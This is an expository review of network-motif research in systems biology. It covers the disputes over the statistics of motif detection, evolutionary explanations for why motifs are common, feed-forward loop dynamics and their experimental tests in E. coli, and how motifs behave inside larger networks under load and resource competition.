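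When nodes connect mostly to nearby nodes and X connects to both Y and Z, both are probably near X and therefore near each other, so an edge between Y and Z is likely too. Swapping the ends of edges breaks up these neighbourhoods and their triangles. Neurons in the worm also connect mostly to nearby neurons, so the worm's motifs could have the same origin.

Artzy-Randrup and colleagues also grew networks by *preferential attachment*, in which each new node tends to link to nodes that already have many links. The feed-forward loop was over-represented when every edge ran from the older node to the newer one, and under-represented when edges pointed in random directions. Neither kind of network had evolved, though the usual reading of these results would be that evolution favoured the loop in the first and disfavoured it in the second.

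The objection about distance does not apply to *E. coli*. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues accept that a spatial null model (randomised networks that preserve the tendency to link to neighbours) would be unsuitable for gene regulation, where a transcription factor can reach a promoter anywhere in the cell. The preferential-attachment result is more worrying for gene regulation because it depends only on how a network grows.

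Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004) published a reply, *Response to comment on "network motifs"*, in the same issue. According to Pythagorean, in the physics forum discussion *Coevolution of spatial and synaptic distribution of neurons in C elegans*, they argued that the neurons' layout is itself a product of selection. That may be true, but it partly concedes the criticism, because if selection favoured short wires and triangles followed, then selection explains the triangles even if they do nothing useful.

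Itzkovitz and Alon, in *Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks*, gave a more testable answer. If three neighbouring nodes are joined by three one-way edges, each equally likely to point either way, two of the eight possible arrangements are feedback loops and six are feed-forward loops. A purely spatial network should therefore have feedback and feed-forward loops in the ratio 1:3. For strong synapses in the worm the ratio is 0:40, which distance alone can't explain.

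Distance combined with a preferred direction can, however, rule out feedback loops, because no loop can close if all edges in a neighbourhood run the same way, say from the sensory side to the motor side. Itzkovitz and Alon included this case and still found a mismatch in other patterns. For two four-node patterns whose nodes have matching degrees, the one-way spatial model predicts a ratio of 0.8 to 1, whereas the ratio among the worm's strong synapses is 0.08 to 1. Their simple spatial models therefore do not reproduce the worm's wiring, but a richer model with no selection for motifs still might.

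### What the p-values assume

*Intrinsic limitations in mainstream methods of identifying network motifs in biology* (2020) criticises the statistics used after the disputed choice of random networks has been made. There are over 1.5 million possible six-node patterns, so a researcher who tests them all should expect one or two to reach a p-value of one in a million by chance. Telling these from real motifs requires much smaller p-values, and estimating a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰ by direct counting would take around 10 billion randomised networks. Researchers therefore usually generate a thousand or so, compute Z, and convert it to a p-value by assuming that the random counts follow a normal distribution.

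Motif counts in randomized networks often don't follow a normal distribution. The 2020 paper gives examples in which the counts have several separate peaks. In one case, a published Z of 2,011.9 implies a p-value of about 10⁻⁸⁷⁸⁹⁵⁹, although no motif in that network could have a p-value below 10⁻²⁰⁵³⁸. The edge-swapping algorithm may also fail to sample the possible networks evenly. Four runs on the *E. coli* network gave p-values for the same pattern that ranged from 0.011 to 10⁻²⁹.

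Two further problems would remain even with perfect sampling. First, the counts of different patterns depend on one another, so testing each one separately can turn one peculiarity of a network into several "motifs". Second, some programs report a pattern's concentration, its share of all subgraphs of the same size, instead of its count. The paper includes a constructed network in which the two measures always move in opposite directions, so the same pattern would be over-represented by one and under-represented by the other.

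These criticisms most weaken searches for large motifs and comparisons between tiny p-values. The original *E. coli* result holds up better, because Shen-Orr and colleagues estimated its significance by counting loops in 1,000 randomised networks, without assuming a normal distribution, and got the same results with two randomising algorithms. The feed-forward loop also remained highly significant when they removed or rearranged a quarter of the edges. But we can't read much into the difference between a Z of 10 and a Z of 14.

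The same paper proposes *anchored motifs* as a partial remedy. Researchers fix one node of the pattern at a particular node of the network, count the copies that include it, and repeat for every node in the network. For three-node patterns and a simple null model, the distribution of each count is known, so researchers don't have to assume its shape.

By 2024 network scientists had also developed an alternative that needs no randomised comparison. They assume that a network was built from copies of small subgraphs as well as single edges, and they infer which set of subgraphs gives the shortest description of the network. In the simplest encoding, naming one of 424 operons takes about 8.7 bits. Listing three edges separately takes six names, or 52 bits, while listing a feed-forward loop as a unit takes only three names, or 26 bits. If a second loop shares the X → Y edge with the first, listing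 it as a unit saves only 9 bits, because the alternative is to add just two edges. A pattern is included if it saves more bits in total than it takes to describe the pattern itself.

That treatment of overlap is an advantage because the 40 loops in *E. coli* are not independent. They come from 22 systems and involve only 10 different factors in the role of X. The method also assigns the network's edges to particular copies of particular subgraphs, which a list of Z scores cannot do, and it can search among larger patterns without testing each of the 9,364 connected five-node forms separately. However, researchers still have to choose an encoding, which determines what counts as simple, and the resulting description covers only the network's wiring, not its behaviour.

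### Selected, or left over from how genomes change?

In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon (2005) offered an account of how selection could make a motif genuinely over-represented. They evolved simulated logic circuits by random mutation, keeping those that came closest to computing a target function of four inputs. One target was "exactly one of X and Y is on, and exactly one of Z and W is on". With this target fixed, evolution typically produced tangled circuits with no clear parts.

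Then they switched the target every 20 generations between that function and the same one with "or" in place of the middle "and". Both targets contain the same two subproblems and differ only in how they combine the answers. Under these *modularly varying goals*, the circuits developed a separate part for each subproblem and could adapt to a switch with a few changes. Network motifs also appeared. Kashtan and Alon obtained similar results with small simulated neural networks that had to recognise patterns.

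The simulations show that a changing environment can favour modules if its demands change in a modular way. They do not show whether *E. coli* evolved under such conditions. Selection in these experiments acted only on the output of the whole circuit and did not reward motifs themselves, so even here the motifs arose indirectly.

Otto Cordero and Paulien Hogeweg (2006), in *Feed-forward loop circuits as a side effect of genome evolution*, simulated genomes in which genes and the binding sites that control them were duplicated, deleted and mutated at random, with no selection for circuits. Feed-forward loops still became over-represented.

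For example, suppose X regulates itself and Z. A copying error duplicates X and its promoter, producing a second gene, Y. At first X and Y regulate themselves, each other and Z. If X's promoter then loses its binding site, X still regulates Y, and both still regulate Z. These two changes have made a feed-forward loop. A bi-fan takes only one change, the duplication of a factor with two targets.

Feed-forward loops in *E. coli* mostly don't have the signs this route would predict. A loop is *coherent* if X's direct effect on Z has the same sign as its effect through Y. If X represses itself, it will also repress its copy, Y, and the resulting loop is incoherent. Shen-Orr and colleagues report that about 70 per cent of self-regulating factors in *E. coli* repress themselves, so this route should mostly yield incoherent loops. They counted 34 coherent loops (against 4.4 ± 3 at random) and only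 6 incoherent ones (against 2.5 ± 2). They took the imbalance as an indication of functional design. It could also mean that most loops arose in another way, for example when Z gained a binding site for Y, or that signs changed after the duplication.

In *The evolution of genetic networks by non-adaptive processes* (2007), the geneticist Michael Lynch argued more generally that mutation, recombination and genetic drift (random changes in how common a gene variant is) can readily produce many features of known gene networks. He questioned whether selection is necessary, or even sufficient, to explain them. Neither Lynch nor Cordero and Hogeweg showed that selection played no part in the *E. coli* loops. But if mutation alone can make a pattern common, the fact that it is common is weak evidence that selection favoured it.

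### From a count to a function

Shen-Orr and colleagues wrote only that high frequency "suggests" that motifs may have specific functions. Using frequency to choose what to study worked well, because it led them to the feed-forward loop, which their model predicted could ignore brief signals. But that prediction came from equations that rely on assumptions about how Z combines its two inputs, and the count includes none of those assumptions. The standard count also doesn't separate coherent loops from incoherent ones. Adding signs gives a finer classification but also a longer list of patterns. Szilagyi, Gulyas and colleagues (2026), in *Signed motif analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans neuronal network*, identified 56 significantly over-represented signed patterns in the worm, and researchers still have to work out what, if anything, each one does.

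Rarity is also poor evidence that a pattern lacks a function, since a cell may need only one clock circuit. Milo and colleagues acknowledged that their approach would miss patterns that are important but not statistically significant.

"Function" can also mean the reason a pattern exists, which even a complete account of what the pattern does today may not explain. *The Epistemology of Causal Selection* uses motif research to argue that we sometimes need to know about the processes that produced a system as well as its present causal structure. For example, a feed-forward loop that filters signals well might have arisen by duplication, and selection might then have preserved it because it filters signals or for another reason.

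Artzy-Randrup and colleagues suggested checking whether cells in diverse organisms tend to use the same motif for the same job, such as controlling a particular protein. This bears on the question more directly than any count within one network. Shared ancestry could also produce such a match, so the informative cases would be lineages in which the circuit for that job evolved independently.

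## 2003–2016: How far a motif's wiring fixes what it does

Alon's group first tested the version of the feed-forward loop in which all three edges are activating. They assumed that Z's promoter works as an *AND gate*, so the cell makes Z only when X and Y are both active. From this they predicted a delay when a signal begins but not when it ends, and then looked for it in living bacteria.

### Deriving the delay

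Suppose a signal switches X on at time 0. The cell already contains X in an inactive form, so X starts to act almost at once, but the cell still has to make Y. It produces Y at a constant rate β and loses it, through breakdown and dilution by growth, at a rate α times its concentration. So dY/dt = β − αY, and Y rises from zero towards a steady level Yst = β/α:

Y(t) = Yst(1 − e^(−αt))

Production of Z starts at the time T when Y reaches K, the threshold of Z's promoter. If we set Y(T) = K and solve for T, we get:

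T = (1/α) ln[1/(1 − K/Yst)]

With a half-life of 30 minutes, α is ln 2/30, or about 0.023 per minute. If K is half of Yst, the logarithm equals ln 2 and T is 30 minutes. A signal that lasts 20 minutes brings Y to 37 per cent of Yst, which is below K, so the cell makes no Z. When a longer signal ends, X stops acting immediately and the AND gate closes, so production of Z stops without a delay.

With an *OR gate*, either X or Y is enough to turn Z on, so the delay comes when the signal stops instead of when it starts. X turns Z on at once. After the signal stops, Y decays as Yst e^(−αt) and keeps Z on until Y falls below K, which takes (1/α) ln(Yst/K).

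| K/Yst | AND gate: delay after the signal starts | OR gate: delay after the signal stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 0.5 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 0.9 | 100 minutes | 5 minutes |
| above 1 | the cell never makes Z | none |

The arrows are the same in every cell of this table. The gate determines whether the delay comes at the start or the end of the signal, and the ratio K/Yst determines how long the delay is, or whether Z responds at all. *Nonlinear delay differential equations and their application to modeling biological network motifs* reaches a similar conclusion with a more general model, in which the main behaviours of feed-forward loops result from the difference in delay between the two routes to Z and from the logic at Z.

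The filter's response also depends on recent signals. If a second 20-minute signal starts 10 minutes after the first ends, Y has by then fallen only to 29 per cent of Yst. Y crosses the halfway threshold 15 minutes into the second signal, and the cell makes Z for the last five minutes.

### The delay in living bacteria

Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon (2003), in *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element*, tested the prediction in the genes that *E. coli* uses to digest the sugar arabinose. X is the transcription factor CRP, which becomes active in the presence of cAMP, a small molecule that the bacterium makes when glucose is scarce. Y is AraC, which arabinose activates, and Z is the set of digestion genes. They added or removed cAMP in a single step and tracked the response with green fluorescent protein. For comparison, they used the genes for digesting lactose,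 which CRP also activates but without a feed-forward loop.

When the team added cAMP, the arabinose genes switched on about 20 minutes later than the lactose genes, but there was no such delay after they removed it. Stray pulses of cAMP that occur as the bacteria move between growth conditions last about as long as this delay, so the loop could plausibly keep the cell from making enzymes it does not need.

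Comparing two different sets of genes can't by itself show that the loop causes the delay. A later experiment on the genes for flagella, the rotating filaments the bacterium uses to swim, had a more direct control. These genes' promoters work roughly as OR gates, and production continued for about an hour after the signal stopped, as the theory predicts. When the experimenters deleted the gene in the role of Y, production stopped at once.

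### A pulse and a faster response

In the most common incoherent loop, X activates both Z and Y, but Y represses Z. When X becomes active, Z rises quickly. Meanwhile, Y accumulates, and once it crosses its threshold, it cuts the production of Z. If the repression is complete, Z falls back to zero, producing a pulse. If it is partial, Z overshoots and then settles at a lower level, Zst.

The overshoot lets the cell reach that level sooner. Let F be the factor by which Y reduces the production of Z. Until Y acts, Z rises toward F times Zst, so its response time, the time it takes to reach half of Zst, is (1/α) ln[2F/(2F − 1)], provided that Y has not crossed its threshold by then. Without repression, F is 1 and the response time is one half-life. For a stable protein, which the cell loses only through growth, one half-life is one cell generation, and F = 10 shortens the response time to 0.07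 generations.

In *The Incoherent Feed-forward Loop Accelerates the Response-time of the gal System* (2006), Mangan, Itzkovitz and colleagues looked for this effect in the *E. coli* genes for digesting galactose. CRP is again X, the repressor GalS is Y, and the operon galETK is Z. They grew bacteria on a little glucose and plenty of another sugar, mannose, so that CRP became active when the glucose ran out. The galETK promoter reached half its final output after 0.34 ± 0.04 generations, which corresponds to an F of about 2.4 in the simple model above. The lactose genes took more than one generation. The galactose genes also took more than one generation when the experimenters added D-fucose, which detaches GalS from the DNA. A promoter without the repressor's main binding site took about one generation.

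That mutation also removed the site where a second repressor, GalR, binds, so it did more than disable the loop. But the cell makes GalR all the time, and a constant repressor shouldn't speed anything up. Mangan and colleagues stress that the loop worked as predicted even though several other feedback loops act on the same genes.

The team also updated the count of loops, which larger databases had raised to 138 in *E. coli*. About a third of these were incoherent loops of this one type, compared with 6 of the original 40. Incomplete data must therefore have produced some of the imbalance that Shen-Orr and colleagues had interpreted as design.

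These experiments support constancy about as well as one could ask. A few lines of algebra predicted the direction of each effect, and the effects appeared in natural systems. However, the D-fucose result can also count against constancy. The same proteins can bind the same promoters with and without the chemical, so the wiring diagram is the same, but the response is faster only without it. At intermediate doses, the overshoot shrank gradually. We can say that the edge from GalS to galETK stopped working, which changes the wiring, or that the wiring stayed the same and its function changed. Either way, no one could predict the behaviour from the diagram alone.

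### One loop, several functions

Researchers soon credited the same incoherent loop with further functions. Goentoro, Shoval and colleagues (2009) showed in *The incoherent feedforward loop can provide fold-change detection in gene regulation* that the loop can respond to the ratio between a new signal and the old one rather than to the absolute change. Suppose Y is made in proportion to X, and Z in proportion to X/Y. If X and Y both start at twice their usual levels and X then doubles, X/Y takes the same values over time as it would if they had started at their usual levels, so the pulse of Z is identical. This requires X to be far from saturating the promoters and Y to be a strong repressor.

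Kaplan and colleagues (2008), in *The incoherent feed-forward loop can generate non-monotonic input functions for genes*, found another behaviour in the galactose system itself. Its output first rose and then fell as the signal increased, because at high signal levels the repressor's effect grew relative to the activator's.

These functions are compatible, and one loop may perform several of them. Wall, Dunlop and Hlavacek (2005), in *Multiple Functions of a Feed-Forward-Loop Gene Circuit*, found sharper differences among loops whose three edges all repress. They identified three natural examples in *E. coli*. In two of these, a single signal affects both X and Y, whereas earlier models had given each factor its own signal. A signal may enable an edge, block it or leave it alone, so three edges give 27 combinations. They set aside the trivial and mirror-image cases and simulated the other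 12 with 681,472 combinations of parameters. Together, the circuits showed 13 different patterns of steady output at low, medium and high levels of signal.

An earlier model had predicted that the signal would lower the output of one of these variants, in which it enables both of X's edges. Wall and colleagues found that the signal lowered the output with 37 per cent of the parameter combinations, raised it with 13 per cent and made no difference with the other 50 per cent. So the wiring, the signs and the action of the signal together do not determine whether Z goes up or down. When the signal blocked all three edges, however, it raised the output with 80 per cent of the combinations and lowered it with none. Some wirings constrain function much more than others, although these percentages are shares of simulated combinations and do not measure how often cells use them.

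One of their natural examples again includes GalS. GalR represses the gene for GalS, and both repress the galactose operon. The operon therefore belongs to two incoherent loops of different types, one with CRP as X and the other with GalR as X. A researcher looking up the function of the loop that controls the operon would find two entries.

### Five versions of the bi-fan

The feed-forward loop might be unusually versatile. Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006), in *Network motifs: Structure does not determine function*, studied a different motif, the bi-fan, in which X and Y both act on Z and W. They found that the signs of these interactions differed among examples from baker's yeast. In variants A and D, each output has one activator and one repressor. In B, only one output does. In C, all four edges activate, and each output needs both factors. They added a fifth variant, C′, which has the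 same edges as C but promoters that need only one factor.

Their model follows molecules through each step of gene expression:

- promoter + transcription factors ⇌ Q, a promoter ready for copying
- Q + polymerase ⇌ Q*, where polymerase is the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA
- Q* → Q + polymerase + M, where M is one RNA copy of the gene
- M → M + P, where P is the protein

Each reaction's rate is a rate constant multiplied by the amounts of its reactants. The amount of RNA, for example, changes at a rate of kQ* minus the rate at which RNA is lost. Four genes and all their intermediate complexes need about 30 rate equations. The cell starts with one copy of each gene and 30 polymerase molecules per gene.

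Ingram and colleagues then gave the five variants the same rate constants and the same inputs. In one set of tests they held the inputs steady, with both factors high, or one high and the other low or absent. Variant A passed its two inputs through to its two outputs. C produced its proteins only when both inputs were high, like an AND gate, and C′ produced them when either was high, like an OR gate. They also switched each input on for an hour, first both together and then one after the other, in both orders. The variants differed in the total amount of protein, the steepness of the response and the time of its peak. They concluded that the bi-fan has no characteristic behaviour.

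The result is less damaging to Alon's group than the title suggests, because the derivation of the delay specified both the signs, which differ between A and C, and the gates, which differ between C and C′. The use of motif counts suffers more, because a search that ignores signs puts all five variants in one class. If we find 200 bi-fans in a network, we cannot tell from the count whether they are AND gates, OR gates or neither. This evidence comes from simulation, but Prill, Iglesias and Levchenko (2005), in *Dynamic Properties of Network Motifs Contribute to Biological Network Organization*, point out that experiments with small synthetic gene circuits had already shown that the same wiring can produce different behaviour.

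### Seventeen million circuits

Payne and Wagner (2015), in *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits*, examined every possible circuit of three on/off genes instead of choosing examples. The three genes have 2³ = 8 joint states, and a gene's rule determines whether it will be on or off after each of them. There are 2⁸ = 256 such rules, and each gene can have any of them, so there are 256³ = 16,777,216 circuits. Payne and Wagner drew an edge from one gene to another only if the second gene's rule depends on the state of the first. They then grouped the circuits into 104 wiring patterns, which include edges from a gene to itself but ignore signs. They call all 104 patterns "motifs", whether or not they recur in any real network.

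Payne and Wagner defined a function as a starting state paired with the steady state that the circuit reaches from it. Eight starting states and eight possible end states give 64 single functions. A circuit can also reach different end states from different starts, and they counted each possible set of such pairs as a further function, which brings the total to 32,399.

Each of the 104 motifs can have at least 12 functions, depending on the rules. For 93 of them the number is over 100, and the median is 994. No single function predominates in a motif. Even in the fully connected pattern, which has 28,990 functions, the most common one occurs in only 2 per cent of the circuits. A function usually does not identify its motif either, since 77 per cent of the functions occur in more than one motif. In real cells, for example, a gene that represses itself reaches its steady level faster, as does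 the incoherent loop's target.

How strongly these numbers count against constancy depends heavily on the definition of a function. The three-node feedback loop has the minimum of 12 functions. When the loop is positive, it has two steady states that are opposites of each other, such as all on and all off. Across the possible signs, there are eight such states and four opposite pairs, which together make up the 12 functions. An engineer would describe all of them as storing one bit. A negative loop, such as the ring of three repressing genes, never settles and so has no function by this definition.

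The feed-forward loop has 64 functions, as many as three genes with no connections at all. Nothing regulates X, so its rule sets it permanently on or off. Y is fixed a step later, and Z a step after that. The loop therefore always ends in the same state wherever it starts, just as three unconnected genes would. In the *E. coli* experiments, however, a signal switched X on and kept it on for a while, and this model has no such signal. Payne and Wagner acknowledge that they can't describe a circuit as a delay or an accelerator, because their genes have no rates of production or breakdown. Their study shows that unsigned arrows barely constrain a circuit's final state, but it does not contradict the 20-minute delay.

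They also note that a classification with signs would contain more motifs, some of which might have fewer than 12 functions. They found that wiring matters more when a circuit must perform more functions. On average, 89 per cent of motifs can perform a given single function, but only 42 per cent can perform a given pair. For 23 per cent of all the functions, only one motif works.

### What wiring does constrain

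Ten years earlier, Prill and colleagues had asked whether the arrows alone might determine if a circuit returns smoothly to its steady state after a small disturbance. For small disturbances, a number a_ij describes how strongly node j affects node i, and each node has a negative number a_ii for its own decay. The *structural stability score* of a wiring pattern is the probability that the circuit returns to its steady state without oscillating when the signs and strengths vary.

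When two nodes with decay terms of −0.3 and −0.7 act on each other, small disturbances grow or shrink at rates of −0.5 ± √(0.04 + k), where k is the product of the two connections. If k is above 0.21, one rate is positive and the disturbance grows. If k is below −0.04, the square root is imaginary and the pair oscillates. The pair settles smoothly only between these values, which happens about 35 per cent of the time if each connection is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. A circuit without feedback always settles smoothly, because its rates are the decay terms, which are all negative.

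Prill and colleagues scored all 13 three-node and 199 four-node patterns for stability. Those without feedback scored 1, those with a single two-node loop about 0.4, and the rest below 0.2. They then compared the scores with how common the patterns are in three gene-regulation networks (*E. coli*, yeast and fruit-fly development), a signalling network, and the neurons of *C. elegans*. Among patterns with the same number of edges, stable ones tended to be over-represented. All five networks had an excess of feed-forward loops, and none had an excess of three-node feedback loops. They proposed that a need for stability shapes networks, but accepted that structure and dynamics do not match one to one.

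Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, replied directly to Payne and Wagner. They used the same 104 motifs and the same kind of on/off model, but ignored which particular states a circuit passes through and recorded only the overall pattern of movement. The *basin* of a steady state or cycle is the set of starting states that lead to it. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of starting states in each basin, the *basin entropy* is

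S = −(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + …)

Basin entropy is zero when every starting state leads to the same outcome and largest when each leads to a different one. A positive three-node loop has basins of one, one, three and three states, so its entropy is 1.26. Ahnert and Fink averaged this entropy over the distinct patterns of movement that each motif can produce. They also counted the different cycle lengths, treating a steady state as a cycle of length one.

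The feed-forward loop's rules can be set in 128 ways, which produce seven patterns of movement, each with one basin and one steady state. The feedback loop can have cycles of one, two, three or six steps. Across all 104 motifs, those with feedback generally had more cycle lengths than those without. Wiring constrains the number of basins and the cycle lengths, and for the feed-forward loop it fixes both.

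Some of the other values depend on how the model updates its genes. Ahnert and Fink, like Payne and Wagner, updated all three genes simultaneously, which Thomas had rejected as unrealistic. If the genes change one at a time, the three-step cycles disappear and every starting state leads to one of the two steady states. The result for the feed-forward loop still holds, because the loop ends in the same state regardless of the order in which its genes change.

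Ahnert and Fink also compared their measures with the abundance of the 13 connected patterns in four biological networks. With the patterns in a fixed order, they found that increases in basin entropy from one pattern to the next went with decreases in abundance (correlation −0.79, p-value about 4 × 10⁻¹¹). That p-value is what 48 independent points would give, or 12 steps in each of four networks. But Milo and his colleagues had grouped these networks into one family because their motif profiles were so similar, so the points are far from independent. The correlation also doesn't show that cells avoid feedback because of its dynamics, because anything else that made feedback loops rare, such as the one-way wiring from sensory to motor neurons, would also produce it.

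### How finely to define a function

The same two motifs look very different under these measures.

| Measure | Feed-forward loop | Three-node feedback loop |
|---|---|---|
| Functions in Payne and Wagner's sense | 64 | 12 |
| Different cycle lengths (Ahnert and Fink) | 1 | 4 |
| Average basin entropy (Ahnert and Fink) | 0 | 0.36 |
| Structural stability score (Prill and colleagues) | 1 | about 0.2 |

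The feed-forward loop is the more versatile of the two by the first measure, but as predictable as a circuit can be by the others. These results are compatible because only the first measure distinguishes a loop that ends with Z on from one that ends with Z off.

The coarse measures favour constancy, but they have little to do with why people became interested in motifs. Three unconnected genes also have a basin entropy of zero, as does a chain in which X regulates Y and Y regulates Z. Every pattern without feedback has a stability score of 1. These measures mostly detect whether a circuit contains feedback, so they add little to Thomas's rules. They can't explain why a cell might have a feed-forward loop instead of a chain.

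The delay lies between these extremes. If all three edges activate and Z has an AND gate, Z responds with a delay when the signal starts but not when it ends, for any K below Yst. This result has the constancy over a range that Wimsatt recommends, and it explains something about the cell. Predicting it also takes more information than the arrows contain. Eight combinations of signs and two gates give 16 versions of the feed-forward loop, and real promoters do not always fit either gate. The galactose promoter, for instance, has some activity even in glucose, when a strict AND gate would allow none. Payne and Wagner regard predicting a promoter's logic from its DNA sequence as an unsolved problem, so researchers usually have to measure it.

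Macía, Widder and Solé (2009), in *Specialized or flexible feed-forward loop motifs*, took a different middle position by calculating how probable each response is for a given version of the loop. A motif's function is then described by probabilities, which can help researchers decide what to test first. Singh and colleagues, by contrast, still wrote in 2026 that each motif performs distinct information-processing roles. That claim is defensible for motifs whose signs and gates are specified, but not for motifs defined only by their pattern of arrows.

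A motif's function must be defined most precisely when motifs are combined. Suppose an incoherent loop produces a 20-minute pulse that feeds a coherent loop with an AND gate. If the second loop has a 5-minute delay, its target switches on for 15 minutes, but if the delay is 30 minutes, the target stays off. The names "pulse generator" and "delay" fit the two loops in both cases, but predicting what the pair does also requires knowing how long the pulse and the delay last.

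## 2005–2023: What happens to a motif inside a larger network

The two loops in that example meet at a single point, but motifs in real gene networks overlap heavily. Mazurie, Bottani and Vergassola (2005), in *An evolutionary and functional assessment of regulatory network motifs*, found 504 copies of motifs in a map of gene regulation and protein binding in baker's yeast. Only four shared no gene or edge with another copy. The 504 copies involve 256 genes, but would involve 1,487 if none overlapped.

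### Motifs in five yeast processes

Mazurie and colleagues first asked whether evolution preserves motifs as units. If it does, a related species should tend to have either all of a motif's genes or none. For each three-gene pattern, they counted how many of four other yeast species had some but not all of its genes. The counts for the 481 copies of three-gene motifs did not differ significantly from those for the full set of 9,962 connected three-gene patterns (p = 0.35). Both groups differed clearly from genes picked at random. Interacting genes therefore seem to stay together, but belonging to an over-represented pattern makes no detectable difference.

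The test tracks whether genes survive across species, but not whether they still regulate each other. All three genes of a feed-forward loop could survive in a species where one no longer regulates another, and a loop could persist after a different gene took over one of its roles. The test found no sign that selection preserved the motifs, but it could have missed such selection.

The team then looked at five well-understood biological processes. In some of them, the motifs lie between the part that receives a signal and the part that responds to it, where a filter or a delay would be useful. The motifs did not carry out the main signal-processing steps in any of the five.

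The system that protects yeast against toxic substances contains eight feed-forward loops, all with the transcription factor PDR1 as X and PDR3 as Y. But PDR1 has only a weak effect on PDR3, the two respond to different signals, and nobody had shown that they cooperate at their shared targets, as an AND gate would require. An OR gate could still produce a delay at the end of a signal, but only if PDR1 had more control over PDR3 than it does. Mazurie and colleagues concluded that the loops appear because the diagram combines interactions that happen at different times.

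In the pathway that makes the amino acid methionine, three of the motifs do not exist. The database listed the proteins Cbf1, Met4 and Met28 as three separate regulators, but they always act together as one complex. The diagram also leaves out an important negative loop, in which Met4 switches on a gene whose protein triggers Met4's destruction when one of the pathway's end products accumulates.

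The other three processes are similar. Two genes that help yeast cope with poor nitrogen sources, DAL80 and DEH1, form a motif, but the accepted account of the system works without it. The genes' DNA sequences are so alike that the motif may be left over from a recent duplication. Enzymes control the switch between mating and growing in filaments by adding phosphate to existing proteins, although a loop between STE12 and TEC1 looks like that switch. Entry into meiosis, the cell division that produces spores, depends on several kinds of protein modification and on one promoter with at least ten regulatory elements.

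Five cases are too few to estimate what share of motifs are idle, and Mazurie and colleagues accept that further examples might change their conclusion. Alon's group had studied sugar genes in *E. coli* and found loops that did what the models predicted, so some motifs clearly do work in their natural setting. The yeast cases show how much a researcher has to check before applying such a model to a loop in a database. They also illustrate Wimsatt's interactional complexity, because most of the explanations need facts about protein chemistry as well as gene regulation.

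### Motifs that follow from a task

The opposite approach is to specify what a whole network must do and see which motifs turn up. Burda, Krzywicki and colleagues (2011) did this with 16 simulated genes in *Motifs emerge from function in model gene regulatory networks*. Every gene has a binding site for every transcription factor, and binding strength depends on the number of mismatches between two 12-letter strings. If the cell has 1,000 copies of a factor, a site with three mismatches is occupied about 71 per cent of the time, and a site with five mismatches only about 4 per cent. A gene is active to the extent that its sites hold at least one activator and no repressor.

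Burda and colleagues' program changed letters and signs at random, and accepted or rejected each change so that networks that performed the task accurately came up most often. It therefore sampled the networks that can do the task, without imitating how evolution or an engineer might reach them. The researchers then removed each edge in turn and counted motifs only among the edges whose loss damaged performance.

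Networks that had to hold several stable patterns of activity contained many pairs of genes that repress each other and activate themselves. Networks that had to run through a repeating cycle contained many patterns like the bi-fan, with at least one activating and one repressing edge. As in Kashtan and Alon's simulations, the task of the whole network made motifs common although nothing favoured the motifs themselves. The self-activation arises partly because the model's promoters are all off by default, and two genes that only repressed each other would both stay off.

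In *Organization of feed-forward loop motifs reveals architectural principles*, Gorochowski, Grierson and di Bernardo (2018) also interpret these simulations as showing that each motif had its own function when the task was simple, but that as tasks became more complex, a motif's role could be understood only in the context of the whole network.

### Load and competition

A wiring diagram shows where two motifs overlap, but it doesn't show some other effects of a motif's surroundings. While a transcription factor is attached to one promoter, it can't bind to another, so a circuit's targets affect the circuit that drives them. Engineers call this *retroactivity*. *Retroactivity in the Context of Modularly Structured Biomolecular Systems* explains that the term adapts the idea of load in electrical circuits, where a battery's voltage may drop when someone connects a motor to it.

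Del Vecchio, Ninfa and Sontag analysed the effect in 2008, and a few lines of algebra give its size. Let X be the concentration of free protein, which the cell makes at rate β and loses at rate αX. Let p be the concentration of binding sites downstream, and K the concentration of X at which half of them are full. If binding is fast, the amount bound is C = pX/(X + K). Production and loss change the total amount of protein, so

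d(X + C)/dt = β − αX

C changes pK/(X + K)² times as fast as X does. Substituting this gives

dX/dt = (β − αX) / [1 + pK/(X + K)²]

With K = 1, X = 1 and p = 10, the divisor is 1 + 10/4 = 3.5, so X responds 3.5 times more slowly than it would without the sites. Its steady level is still β/α.

Now suppose the loaded protein is Y in a coherent feed-forward loop with an AND gate. If Y has a half-life of 30 minutes, a steady level of 2 and a threshold of 1 at Z's promoter, the loop delays Z by 30 minutes. Ten units of extra binding sites (with K = 1) lengthen the delay to about 169 minutes if the cell loses only free Y. If growth dilutes bound and free Y alike, free Y levels off at about 0.2 and the cell never makes Z. The extra sites could belong to genes otherwise unrelated to the loop.

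But ten units is a heavy load. If K and X are both 100 molecules per cell, 17 promoters with one copy each slow X by only about 4 per cent. The same promoters on a plasmid with 50 copies per cell would slow it about threefold. Retroactivity is therefore a bigger problem in engineered circuits, which are often built on plasmids, than in most natural loops, though some natural transcription factors have hundreds of binding sites.

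Engineers can insulate a circuit by putting a faster stage between it and its load. If the protein's production and loss both run 35 times faster, its steady level stays the same, and even with the load described above, it responds ten times faster than the original did without a load. A protein that enzymes activate by adding phosphate and deactivate by removing it can respond this quickly, although the process uses the cell's energy. *Dynamical modules in metabolism, cell and developmental biology* (Jaeger and Monk, 2021) discusses a similar separation of time scales in natural networks, called *kinetic insulation*.

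Insulation of this kind does not stop genes from competing for shared resources, such as ribosomes, the structures that translate RNA into protein. Suppose two genes have RNA levels m₁ and m₂, and gene 1's share of the ribosomes is m₁/(1 + m₁ + m₂). If m₁ is 1 and m₂ rises from 0 to 2, gene 1's share falls from a half to a quarter. Gene 2 would appear to repress gene 1, even though neither gene's protein binds to the other gene's promoter.

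*Modular Composition of Gene Transcription Networks* studies retroactivity, the load that downstream components place on upstream ones, in networks where each node takes in several transcription factors and produces one. Such a model lets engineers correct for load rather than assume it is absent. It is harder to defend the hope that parts will behave the same once connected, which goes back at least to Hartwell's 1999 call for a modular cell biology. *Retroactivity in the Context of Modularly Structured Biomolecular Systems* calls living systems "quasi-modular" because they are neither cleanly divided nor fully interconnected.

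### Clusters and hypermotifs

If motifs rarely act alone, researchers can look for combinations that recur. Gorochowski and colleagues did this for feed-forward loops in ten networks, from gene regulation to air traffic. They counted the nodes shared by each pair of loops, added up the counts, and divided the sum by its maximum, which is two nodes per pair. Two loops that share one node score 0.5. In all ten networks, the loops overlapped more than in randomised networks with the same number of loops.

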